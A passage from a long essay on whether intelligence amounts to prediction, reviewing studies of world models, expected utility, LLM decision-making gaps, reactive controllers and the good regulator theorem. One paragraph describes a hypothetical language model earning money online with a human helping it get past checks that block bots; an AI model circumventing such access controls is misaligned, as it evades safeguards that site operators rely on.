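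Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had organised what it knew around masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One of them, the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, didn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was possible.

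Their work on the board game Othello suggests why. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next move, and its training did less to reinforce the others.

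In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more mundane cause for part of the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin with an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and an inverse-square law is hard to find without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

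What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given 100 represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, a network represented the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). These figures measure how well a simple formula can recover each quantity from the network's internal activity. That is an easier test than using the force in a new task, so the figures don't overturn the earlier result.

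The networks that were given more past points made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. This is awkward for the reading of intelligence as prediction, since judging by forecasts alone would favor Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces.

### Learning causes from other people's experiments

Training on prediction may still teach a system about causes. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video-generating models to predict how a lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling it hangs from. Nothing in the training rewarded the models for obeying physical laws. In 63 cases, the researchers then halved the shaking, stopped it or switched it for another kind halfway through. Five of the models produced the right change in the lamp's motion in at least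 53 of the cases, and the sixth did so in 27.

The same five models also reproduced the longer duration of a real pendulum's wide swings, which take about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect accounted for less than 1% of the motion in the training videos. Yet most of the models failed when they had to start from a single picture of a lamp held out at 60 degrees. In one model's video, the lamp stayed at that angle. When shown two seconds of a real swing, the same model continued it correctly. It had learned how pendulums move, but could not tell from one picture what this one was doing. A wrong prediction therefore does not always mean that the predictor has the wrong laws.

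The data probably explain part of the difference from the orbit experiment. Nobody pushed the simulated planets, whereas the lamp videos showed the effects of many different shakes, and the models received each shake as an input. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) similarly distinguishes between models that learn regularities from passive observation and models that predict how an environment responds to actions.

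Newer language models have done better than the networks trained on orbits, though unevenly. In a small test by Vafa and colleagues, three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did badly at filling in missing force values. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), eleven models ran their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. Each model had to submit a written explanation and a program that predicted how particles would move. The best models passed in about half of the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

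In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues made the task harder by not telling the models that there was anything to discover. Twelve models explored simulated rooms, most of which had one altered physical law. GPT-6-Astra found the law and supported it with adequate experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven never did both. When the researchers told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%, so part of the difficulty was noticing that something was odd.

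One of GPT-6-Astra's successes resembles the barometer problem. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each collision was flipping the colour of both, and repeating the same collision could not have shown which. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide, and they stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

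### Grounding and the five definitions

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, by Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, defines intelligence in a way that separates prediction from causal understanding. In their view, an agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causality and learns from experience. They then consider which of these require *grounding*, a consistent link between symbols and things outside the symbols, and which require a body.

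Ma and Narayanan argue that prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics. Motivation does require grounding, because the agent has to rank some situations above others and symbols alone provide no ranking. To understand causes, the agent has to act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs a way to tell good results from bad ones, which also has to come from outside the symbols. But an agent could get all of this in a digital environment. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. It sells code and tests which kinds of work pay best, and a human helps it get past the checks that block bots. They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

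To reach that conclusion, they must show that prediction alone is not intelligence, and they claim that it satisfies none of five established definitions. This is clearly right for most of the five. David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests, included the capacity "to act purposefully", which a weather program lacks. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition includes planning, and that of Ulric Neisser and colleagues includes overcoming obstacles. Legg and Hutter require success in a wide range of environments, and an agent that only predicts would achieve nothing in many of them.

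The exception is the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Forecasting is a skill, so a system that learned to forecast river levels after a week of data, and then crop prices after another week, would seem to satisfy this definition without wanting anything or acting on anything. Ma and Narayanan avoid this result by reading motivation and causal knowledge into Chollet's definition, which mentions neither. A forecaster that never learned anything new would still fail the definition, so their claim holds if "prediction alone" excludes learning. But then Chollet's definition supports adding learning, not causal understanding, to prediction.

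Ma and Narayanan argue that their four properties are *sufficient* for each definition, but their conclusion that intelligence requires grounding follows only if at least one of the grounded properties is *necessary*. Showing that prediction isn't enough doesn't establish that necessity unless the four properties are the only possible ingredients.

Their claim that causal understanding requires interaction also seems too strong. Someone has to intervene, but the learner can simply observe. A child who watches someone else push the barometer needle, and then sees a sunny afternoon, learns that the needle doesn't cause storms. Li's video models also learned without shaking a ceiling themselves. Zhu notes that the text used to train language models is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a system that predicts such text is partly predicting the results of interventions.

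However, no amount of causal knowledge gives an agent motivation. Richens and Everitt's converse result holds whatever the agent wants, as long as the causal model covers the quantities that matter to the agent. Two opposing generals could therefore share a causal model as easily as a forecast.

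## Turning predictions into decisions

An agent with a causal model can work out what each of its possible actions would probably lead to. To choose an action, it also has to weigh the outcomes by how much it wants them. The standard method is to calculate each action's *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent takes that action.

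EU(action) = sum of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain. For one walker, carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 in any weather, while going without has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Going without has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so with no forecast the walker should carry the umbrella.

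### What a forecast is worth

Now the walker gets a forecast that is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. In 100 days, it will predict dry weather on 62, and 56 of those will stay dry. Going without the umbrella on those 62 days gives an average of 9.03, compared with 8 for carrying it. The forecast will predict rain on the other 38 days, and it will rain on 24 of them, so the walker should carry the umbrella on those days. The average over all 100 days is (56 × 10 + 38 × 8) / 100 = 8.64.

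The forecast therefore raises the walker's best expected utility by 0.64. This difference, the best expected utility with the prediction minus the best without it, measures "enhanced decision-making". A perfect forecast would raise the expected utility to 9.4, an improvement of 1.4. Decision theorists call this improvement the expected value of perfect information, and no forecast can add more.

A forecast that is right only 60% of the time doesn't improve the walker's average payoff. When it predicts a dry day, the chance of a dry day is 78%, so leaving the umbrella at home yields 7.78 on average, less than the 8 from carrying it. The walker should therefore carry the umbrella whatever the forecast. The table also gives the average logarithmic score of someone who converts each forecast into a calibrated probability of rain.

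| Forecast | Logarithmic score | Best expected utility | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.61 | 8.00 | 0 |
| Right 60% of the time | −0.59 | 8.00 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | −0.45 | 8.64 | 0.64 |
| Perfect | 0 | 9.40 | 1.40 |

Someone with the 60% forecast predicts slightly better than someone with no forecast, and decides no better. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give a general rule that explains why. When the choice is between acting and holding back, you should act if the probability of the event is at least

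p* = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act when needed)

Carrying an umbrella on a dry day leaves this walker 2 worse off (8 instead of 10), and having none on a wet day leaves the walker 8 worse off. The walker is therefore better off carrying one whenever the chance of rain is above 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. With a forecast that is right 60% of the time, the chance of rain is 39% after a prediction of rain and 22% after a prediction of dry weather, so the walker should carry the umbrella either way. A forecast has to be right more than about 63% of the time to be useful to this walker.

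The same forecast might help another walker. If carrying an umbrella were worth 7.5 to them instead of 8, the threshold would be 25%, and the 60% forecast would improve decisions by 0.15. The improvement depends on both what the walker wants and how good the forecast is.

The forecast's value also depends on whether the walker knows how accurate it is. A walker who mistakes the 60% forecast for the 80% one will follow it, expecting an average of 8.64 but getting 7.88. A walker who knows its accuracy can't do worse on average by hearing it, because they can ignore it.

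### Why the utilities are free

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how a number like the umbrella's 8 can come from a person's choices. The best outcome for the walker is a dry walk with free hands, and the worst is a soaking. If the walker would just as soon carry the umbrella as take a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, the umbrella has a utility of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

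Their theorem is, roughly, that anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent chooses as if maximising expected utility, whether or not they have ever done the calculation. To be consistent, they must be able to compare any two gambles, and their preferences must not run in a circle. No outcome may be so good or bad that no odds could make up for it. Improving one prize in a gamble must improve the gamble, whatever the other prizes are.

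The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of the scale, as with temperature. An improvement of 0.64 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with another person's 0.64. But the walker's gain of 0.64 is 46% of the 1.4 that perfect foresight would bring, and that percentage is the same on every scale.

*If Anyone Builds It* states the result more broadly: anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, though, and the statistician Leonard Savage later derived both the probabilities and the utility function from choices. "Inefficient" here means roughly giving something up for nothing or passing up something free. The website's example is Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they were probably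 sour, letting its failure change its belief about how they taste. If the fox later refuses to pay a rabbit a small amount to fetch them, it has either wasted energy on jumping or missed out on good grapes.

Evidence can show that a probability is wrong, but not that a utility is. If it rains on half of all days, a walker can learn from weather records that a 30% estimate is wrong, but not whether the umbrella is really worth 6. Yamin and colleagues describe a student who has passed none of their first nine courses. That is evidence about whether the student will drop out, but it doesn't settle whether the university should step in. Suppose the university assigns a loss of 100 to unnecessary support and 1,000 to a missed dropout. It should then step in whenever the probability of dropping out is above about 9%. If nobody assigns a loss to unnecessary support, the university can't calculate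 a threshold, however good its forecast is.

To score someone's decisions, an assessor therefore has to find out what that person wants. The theorem requires only that the person's preferences be consistent, and whether a consistent final goal can still be foolish is a separate question.

### Benefiting from a prediction

Chen starts from everyday language and arrives at a similar combination. His amended definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, divides prediction into two kinds and adds gainability, the ability to benefit from a prediction.

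*Spontaneous prediction* needs no outside trigger. Someone planning a trip to a museum in an unfamiliar city can imagine what would happen if they asked a local or read a map, and choose accordingly. People making such predictions rely on prior knowledge and reasoning, keep several outcomes in mind with different probabilities, and revise those probabilities as they learn more. For example, a fan who expected a baseball team to score 5 runs will think 20 much more likely once the team has scored 19.

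*Reactive prediction* begins and ends with an event, as when someone sees a truck coming and jumps aside. It relies on recognising patterns and leaves no time to revise. Chen connects this with reflex games, in which players who have seen the same cue several times in a row often fail to switch when it changes.

In the umbrella example, prediction supplies the probabilities, and gainability supplies the utilities and the list of actions. The list can matter more than the forecast. If the walker thinks of wearing a raincoat, which is worth 9 in any weather, that beats the 8.64 from the 80% forecast. Once the walker has the raincoat, the same forecast adds only 0.02. Chen gives another example, much like a story Aristotle told about the philosopher Thales. Two people predict a good olive harvest equally well. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other thinks to reserve olive presses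 cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time.

For Chen, what counts as a benefit depends on what the subject values. Parents who wear themselves out to give their children a better life can be acting intelligently, and so can someone who accepts injury for their religion or country. This fits expected utility, which counts whatever the agent prefers, regardless of whom it helps. Chen's view also implies that a successful swindler benefits by this standard.

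Chen excludes luck by requiring that the benefit come from an action the subject based on its own prediction. A lottery winner didn't foresee the winning number, so the win doesn't count. Expected utility also excludes this kind of luck, as does Legg and Hutter's standard. If a walker stays dry after leaving the umbrella at home with a 30% chance of rain, the expected utility of that choice is still only 7.

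But Chen's condition excludes more than luck, because a walker who carries an umbrella every day out of habit gets a reliable 8 without predicting anything. To tell whether a benefit came from a prediction, you would have to ask whether the person would have acted differently on a different prediction. By that test, the 60% forecast never benefits the first walker, even when it correctly predicts rain and the umbrella keeps them dry.

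Chen concludes that current AI agents are not truly intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. The claim about spontaneous prediction no longer looks right. Chen considers spontaneous prediction very close to deliberately exploring to test a hypothesis, and GPT-6-Astra did that with the colour-changing balls. The claim about gainability is harder to judge, because it depends on whether a goal that a user sets can count as the system's own benefit.

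### When acting on predictions is only agency

In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) call the capacity to act on predictions *agency*. Intelligence, in their definition, also requires learning from interaction, monitoring whether that learning still works, and adapting when it does not. A system can adapt by changing what it observes, what it can do or which outcomes it can bring about. The barometer's owner would meet this standard by noticing that the needle had become unreliable since the child started playing with it, and buying a second instrument.

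They measure how well a system's interaction with its environment is working by *bi-predictability*:

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

S is the information the agent acts on, A is its action, and S′ is what happens next. H measures the uncertainty in each, and I measures how much knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. P is zero if S and A provide no information about S′, and it can't exceed one half outside quantum physics.

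For a simulated running robot, P was about 0.33. Hafez and colleagues then disturbed the robot in eight ways, such as changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. Over 168 trials, a monitor that tracked P and related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while one that tracked the robot's reward detected 44% and typically took more than four times as long to detect them.

This is good evidence that self-monitoring is useful, but weaker evidence that it is part of intelligence. In the umbrella example, self-monitoring is useful because the walker needs to know if the forecast's accuracy has dropped below 63%. P also doesn't account for utilities. Suppose S′ is whether the walker gets wet. A walker who uses the 80% forecast sensibly has a P of about 0.02, while one who perversely carries the umbrella only when the forecast is dry has a P of about 0.16. The second P is higher because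 frequent soakings after forecasts of rain are easier to predict than the sensible walker's rare ones.

The formal conditions for agency don't match the verbal definition very well either. An agent's state must not completely determine its actions, and its actions must affect what happens next. Predicting the result from the state and action must also leave a different amount of uncertainty than working backwards from the result. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella meets all these conditions without predicting anything. The sensible walker fails the first condition because the forecast completely determines their choice.

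Hafez and colleagues conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. However, they froze the robots' policies before testing, so the robots could not have adapted. An AI agent that writes itself a new program halfway through a task has changed what it can do, which is at least part of what they require for intelligence.

### Knowing better

Everything so far assumes that an agent takes the action it has reason to think best, but people often don't. A smoker may know the risks, want to live to ninety, and still light another cigarette. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*.

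Whether smoking is a bad decision depends on how we determine the smoker's utilities. If we always infer people's utilities from what they do, then the smoker prefers the cigarette. But then nobody can ever fail to act on what they know, so nobody can be faulted under the decision reading. If we instead go by what the smoker says on reflection, smoking is a bad decision and, under the decision reading, counts against the smoker's intelligence. Most people would call the smoker intelligent but weak-willed, so here the definition departs from ordinary use.

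Experiments with language models partly avoid this problem, because the researchers set the goal and can calculate the best action. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested the model Gemma2 27B on a *bandit* problem. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons whose average payouts are unknown. A standard method scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often, then presses the button with the highest score.

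The researchers told the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, 87% of its calculations identified the right button. Even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. It chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction).

Much of this came from trying too few of the options. When Schmied and colleagues had every button pressed once at the start, Gemma2 27B did almost as well as the standard method. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which acted on 42% of its correct calculations, or 50% after further training. But its calculations were correct on only 14% of steps before training and 17% after, so wrong calculations were a bigger problem than failures to act on correct ones.

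The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gap as a difficulty in following a procedure step by step, even when the model can write it down correctly. The remedy is to have an ordinary computer run the procedure. This difficulty doesn't explain Gemma2's behaviour, because Gemma2 had usually finished the calculation correctly and only had to press the button.

### Ability and its use

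Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model can do from how fully it uses its abilities. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A walker who has the 80% forecast but carries the umbrella every day gets 8. The same walker would get 7.5 by tossing a coin and 8.64 by using the forecast, so the walker's goal-directedness is (8 − 7.5) / (8.64 − 7.5), or 0.44.

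The researchers tested eight models on tasks with three to five simulated blocks and a measuring tool whose readings typically varied by about 10%. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers first measured how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would build with equally accurate estimates. Most models did worse than their simulated results in at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of the simulated ones.

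Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that values brevity as well as towers might be making a reasonable trade-off. This is the smoker's problem again, because the researchers set one goal but the model may have had others. Goal-directedness also isn't a measure of intelligence, because a model that is bad at measuring but does its best gets a full score.

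These models are old, and the best newer ones do much better on single decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. The questions included whether to test a patient for kidney disease and whether to vote someone out in the party game Werewolf. The strongest models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well, and it made little difference whether a question described the choice as a bet or in terms of how bad an error would be. Weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities.

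Yamin and colleagues found that small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, made decisions that contradicted the probabilities they had stated. The models also changed those probabilities after receiving the payoffs. Training on worked examples of decisions made them much more consistent, even in subjects the training had not covered.

Reasoning before acting also helps. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a large Qwen3 model often judged correctly that a task needed an outside tool but then didn't use one. This was more common than using a tool it had judged unnecessary, by 43 percentage points. In a version of the model that reasons first, the gap was only 2 points.

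Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it looked for a key and a locked door in a small maze. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then calculated how much expected utility it lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs. The loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning, although the estimated beliefs became less precise. The starting figure is unreliable because the estimated preferences predicted only 29% of the model's choices before reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Three simpler cases, in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it, are more persuasive.

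Longer tasks remain difficult. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four leading models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as port congestion and failing suppliers. The models identified 84–88% of the problems, usually within a week. The paper scores their costs on a scale from 0, for a fixed ordering rule that ignores every warning sign, to 1, for a statistical program that uses the same reports as the models. A score is therefore a share of the gap between the two, like the walker's 46%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23, both worse than the fixed rule.

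In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but bought so much freight protection and extra stock that it was still paying for them after the canal reopened. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that a port was congested and stopped ordering by sea because it counted 104 units in transit as incoming stock, though many were stuck behind the congestion.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on what they know. But Claude's mistake was partly a bad prediction of when those units would arrive. Naming a problem is easier than predicting how long it will last and what each response will cost. The statistical program had the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a verbal description. Some of their apparent failure to act on what they knew was therefore probably a lack of knowledge.

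*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that this gap is the largest source of error for every strong system on a full benchmark of agent tasks, and that it has several causes. A system may fail to put the facts together, be distracted by an irrelevant cue, or pick the wrong next step. Stating the next sub-goal raised one system's score by 16 points, which no amount of extra facts could do. Most people would call these failures lapses of intelligence, and it is right that the decision reading includes them. The smoker's case is different, because the smoker put the facts together correctly and still lit the cigarette.

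## Acting well without predicting

Unlike the smoker, who predicts well but acts badly, many systems act well without predicting. If any of them counts as intelligent, a definition that requires prediction is too narrow.

### Three systems that react

A thermostat responds only to the present temperature, so the room has to get too cold before the heating comes on.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes how a cow regulates its temperature. A centre in the cow's brain works like a thermostat, making the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body starts producing heat before the blood can cool. This may be only a reaction to an earlier sign, even though it looks like prediction.

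James Watt's governor solves a harder problem, which is to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed while its load and steam pressure vary. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. For arms of length *l* on a spindle turning at a rate ω, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

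cos θ = g / (l ω²)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute, and at 47 degrees at 66 turns.

An engineer could have designed a device that repeatedly measured the speed, compared it with a target, calculated a correction and adjusted the valve. Watt's governor does the job without any of those steps. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that it also works without representations. The speed affects the angle of the arms at the same time as the angle affects the speed, so he thought it misleading to treat one as a symbol for the other. In Tonneau's summary, van Gelder proposes that cognition is more like this kind of system than like a digital computer. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it as a stand-in. In the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van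 Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument admits that Bechtel may have a point. Even if Bechtel is right, the angle represents the engine's present speed, not its future speed.

Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes how he built them from layers that run in parallel, each linking perception directly to action. In one early robot, the lowest layer took sonar readings and moved the robot as if every nearby object were pushing it away, and stopped it if something was straight ahead. A second layer chose a new random direction about every ten seconds. A third looked for open space in the distance and steered towards it, correcting the course whenever the lowest layer made the robot swerve.

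None of these layers forecast where a passer-by would be in two seconds, because by then the robot would have new readings. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, meaning looking again is easier than keeping an internal description up to date. The third layer comes closest to representing the future, since it picks a place the robot has not reached yet, but this place is a target, not a prediction. Brooks did not rule out all representation. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his later statement that a robot can have "representations which are partial models of the world".

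In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought, but argued that perception, learning and control still need representations. Looking again helps only if the robot can see what it needs to know. If its charger is out of sight down one of two corridors, it can't find out which way to turn by looking at the junction. A theorem about goals that take several steps, discussed later, makes this objection precise.

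### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby thought they had proved that a good regulator can't do without a model. In their theorem, *S* is the state of the system, *R* is the regulator's action, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = − sum of P(z) log P(z)

as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule

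R = h(S)

so it always responds to the same state with the same action.

Suppose that cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and that a room reaches 20 °C if the regulator heats it on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools it on hot days. A regulator that does this always produces the same outcome, so the entropy of the outcomes is zero. One that tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat leaves the room cold on one day in six, on average, and at 20 °C on the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. It can always lower the entropy by replacing the coin toss with the action that leads to the more common outcome. If two actions led to the same outcome, tossing a coin between them would not raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as unnecessarily complex.

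They concluded that their theorem had changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that a brain has to form models of its environment to regulate it well. But the regulator in the example could be a card with three lines on it, one for each kind of day. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) gives a starker case. If a golf green slopes so that every ball rolls into the hole, the simplest optimal policy is to hold the putter at one fixed angle, say 63 degrees. The angle is a function of where the hole is, since a constant is a function of anything, but it contains no information about the hole.

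The theorem has other weaknesses. It assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state of the system, which leaves nothing to predict. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result either. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F. Conant and Ashby also noted that some needlessly complex optimal regulators might not be models, which contradicts the word "every" in their title.

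### When a reaction is no longer enough

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, called the paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he had seen on a work of mathematics. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a better version, in which information arrives in two stages. The regulator first sees some data *X* and keeps a summary *M*. It then receives further data *Y*, which determine what task it faces, and has to act on *M* and *Y* alone. If it acts optimally, keeps as little information as possible and may face a varied enough set of tasks, then *M* is equivalent to

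P(S | X)

which is the probability of each state of the system, given the first data.

Someone reads a detailed weather report at breakfast and must keep the shortest note that will still guide their later decisions. If they will only have to decide whether to take an umbrella, the note can be "take it" or "leave it". But suppose a friend may ask at noon about any of a hundred plans, such as painting a fence or holding a wedding outdoors, and each is worth cancelling at a different chance of rain. If a plan is worth cancelling above 33%, the answer at 30% differs from the answer at 35%. If any two chances the report might imply would lead to different answers about at least one plan, the note has to record the chance of rain itself and nothing else.

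This is a good argument that prediction is necessary, but only under those conditions. A thermostat always has the same task, so it needs no such summary. A person with unlimited paper could copy out the whole report and wait until noon to calculate the chance of rain. The proof also doesn't cover agents that do fairly well without being optimal. Like Richens and Everitt's theorem, it supports the range reading more than the success reading, because the variety of tasks is what makes a forecast necessary.

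### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Watt's governor can't fully correct for a permanent increase in the engine's load. The valve has to stay further open, so the arms have to stay lower, which they do only if the engine runs a little slower than before. A heater that responds only to the current gap between a room's temperature and the target has the same problem. Suppose the heater supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree that the room is below 20 °C, and the room loses 0.2 kilowatts for each degree that it is warmer than the outside air. If it is 8 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C, where the heater supplies the same 2 kilowatts that the room loses. If it is 2 °C outside, the room settles at 17 °C.

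Engineers correct this with an *integrator*, which keeps a running total of the gap and adds heat in proportion to it. The total rises until the room is at exactly 20 °C. With 8 °C outside, the integrator is by then supplying all of the 2.4 kilowatts that the room needs. There is no longer any gap to respond to, so it goes on supplying the same amount. Steady cold weather and the integrator's output now follow the same rule, in which each value equals the last:

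w(t + 1) = w(t)

An integrator alone can't exactly cancel the difference between warm days and cold nights. If the outside temperature rises and falls smoothly every 24 hours, its hourly departures from the average follow a different rule:

w(t + 1) = 1.93 w(t) − w(t − 1)

To cancel this swing, the controller needs a component that can produce the same rhythm by itself. This is an example of the *internal model principle*, under which a controller can exactly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a generator of that class. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, quote the original 1976 version, in which the controller must use feedback and contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". The requirement applies when the controller must keep working even if the engineers have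 slightly misjudged a property of the room, such as how fast it loses heat.

The 24-hour component comes much closer to prediction than anything in a thermostat. It helps set the heat for the next hour, keeps its rhythm when there is no error to correct, and will be wrong if a cold front arrives. The integrator is a minimal version, equivalent to a forecast that the next hour will be like the present one. But the principle applies only to exact cancellation, so a thermostat that lets the room drift between 19 and 21 °C needs no generator.

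More abstract versions of the principle cover many more kinds of system but are less convincing. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that these versions assume the controller stops responding to the outside world once it is on target. A controller that has to keep correcting for noise to stay within a margin doesn't meet this assumption. These versions also assume that the state of the environment eventually fixes the state of everything else, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify. They add that the "model" in these versions is a correspondence in the engineer's description of the two systems and need not be a mechanism inside the controller.

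Thobani uses a bicycle's suspension to show that such a correspondence need not allow prediction. The length of a spring in the suspension depends on the height of the ground under the wheel, and on suitable terrain the spring meets all the formal conditions for containing a model of that terrain. But the spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it at that moment, so you couldn't lift the bicycle and use the spring to work out what lies further down the road.

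### A model for whom?

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that a model can depend on the observer, and prove a theorem that covers every good regulator. An observer decides which combined states of the agent and its environment count as success. The agent is a good regulator if those states include a set that the system never leaves once inside. For each state of the agent, the observer can then treat the environment states paired with it in that set as the ones the agent believes possible.

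Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and makes no change at 20 °C. The system then cycles through four states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 °C when the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when it is off.

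These beliefs also change sensibly. If the heating is on and the room is at 19 or 20 °C, it should be at 20 or 21 °C a minute later. A reading of 21 °C turns the heating off, and the thermostat then "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. The reading ruled out 20 °C, but the theorem lets an agent forget such details as long as its beliefs never exclude the truth.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way. The result applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief, that the door is in an acceptable position. They call this model trivial. A detective's beliefs change with each clue, and many systems fall somewhere in between. An observer with a different idea of the agent's purpose could attribute different beliefs to it. Biologists also describe the bacterium *E. coli* as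 collecting information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, although their actual models of it are simple dynamical ones, as Wentworth remarks in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

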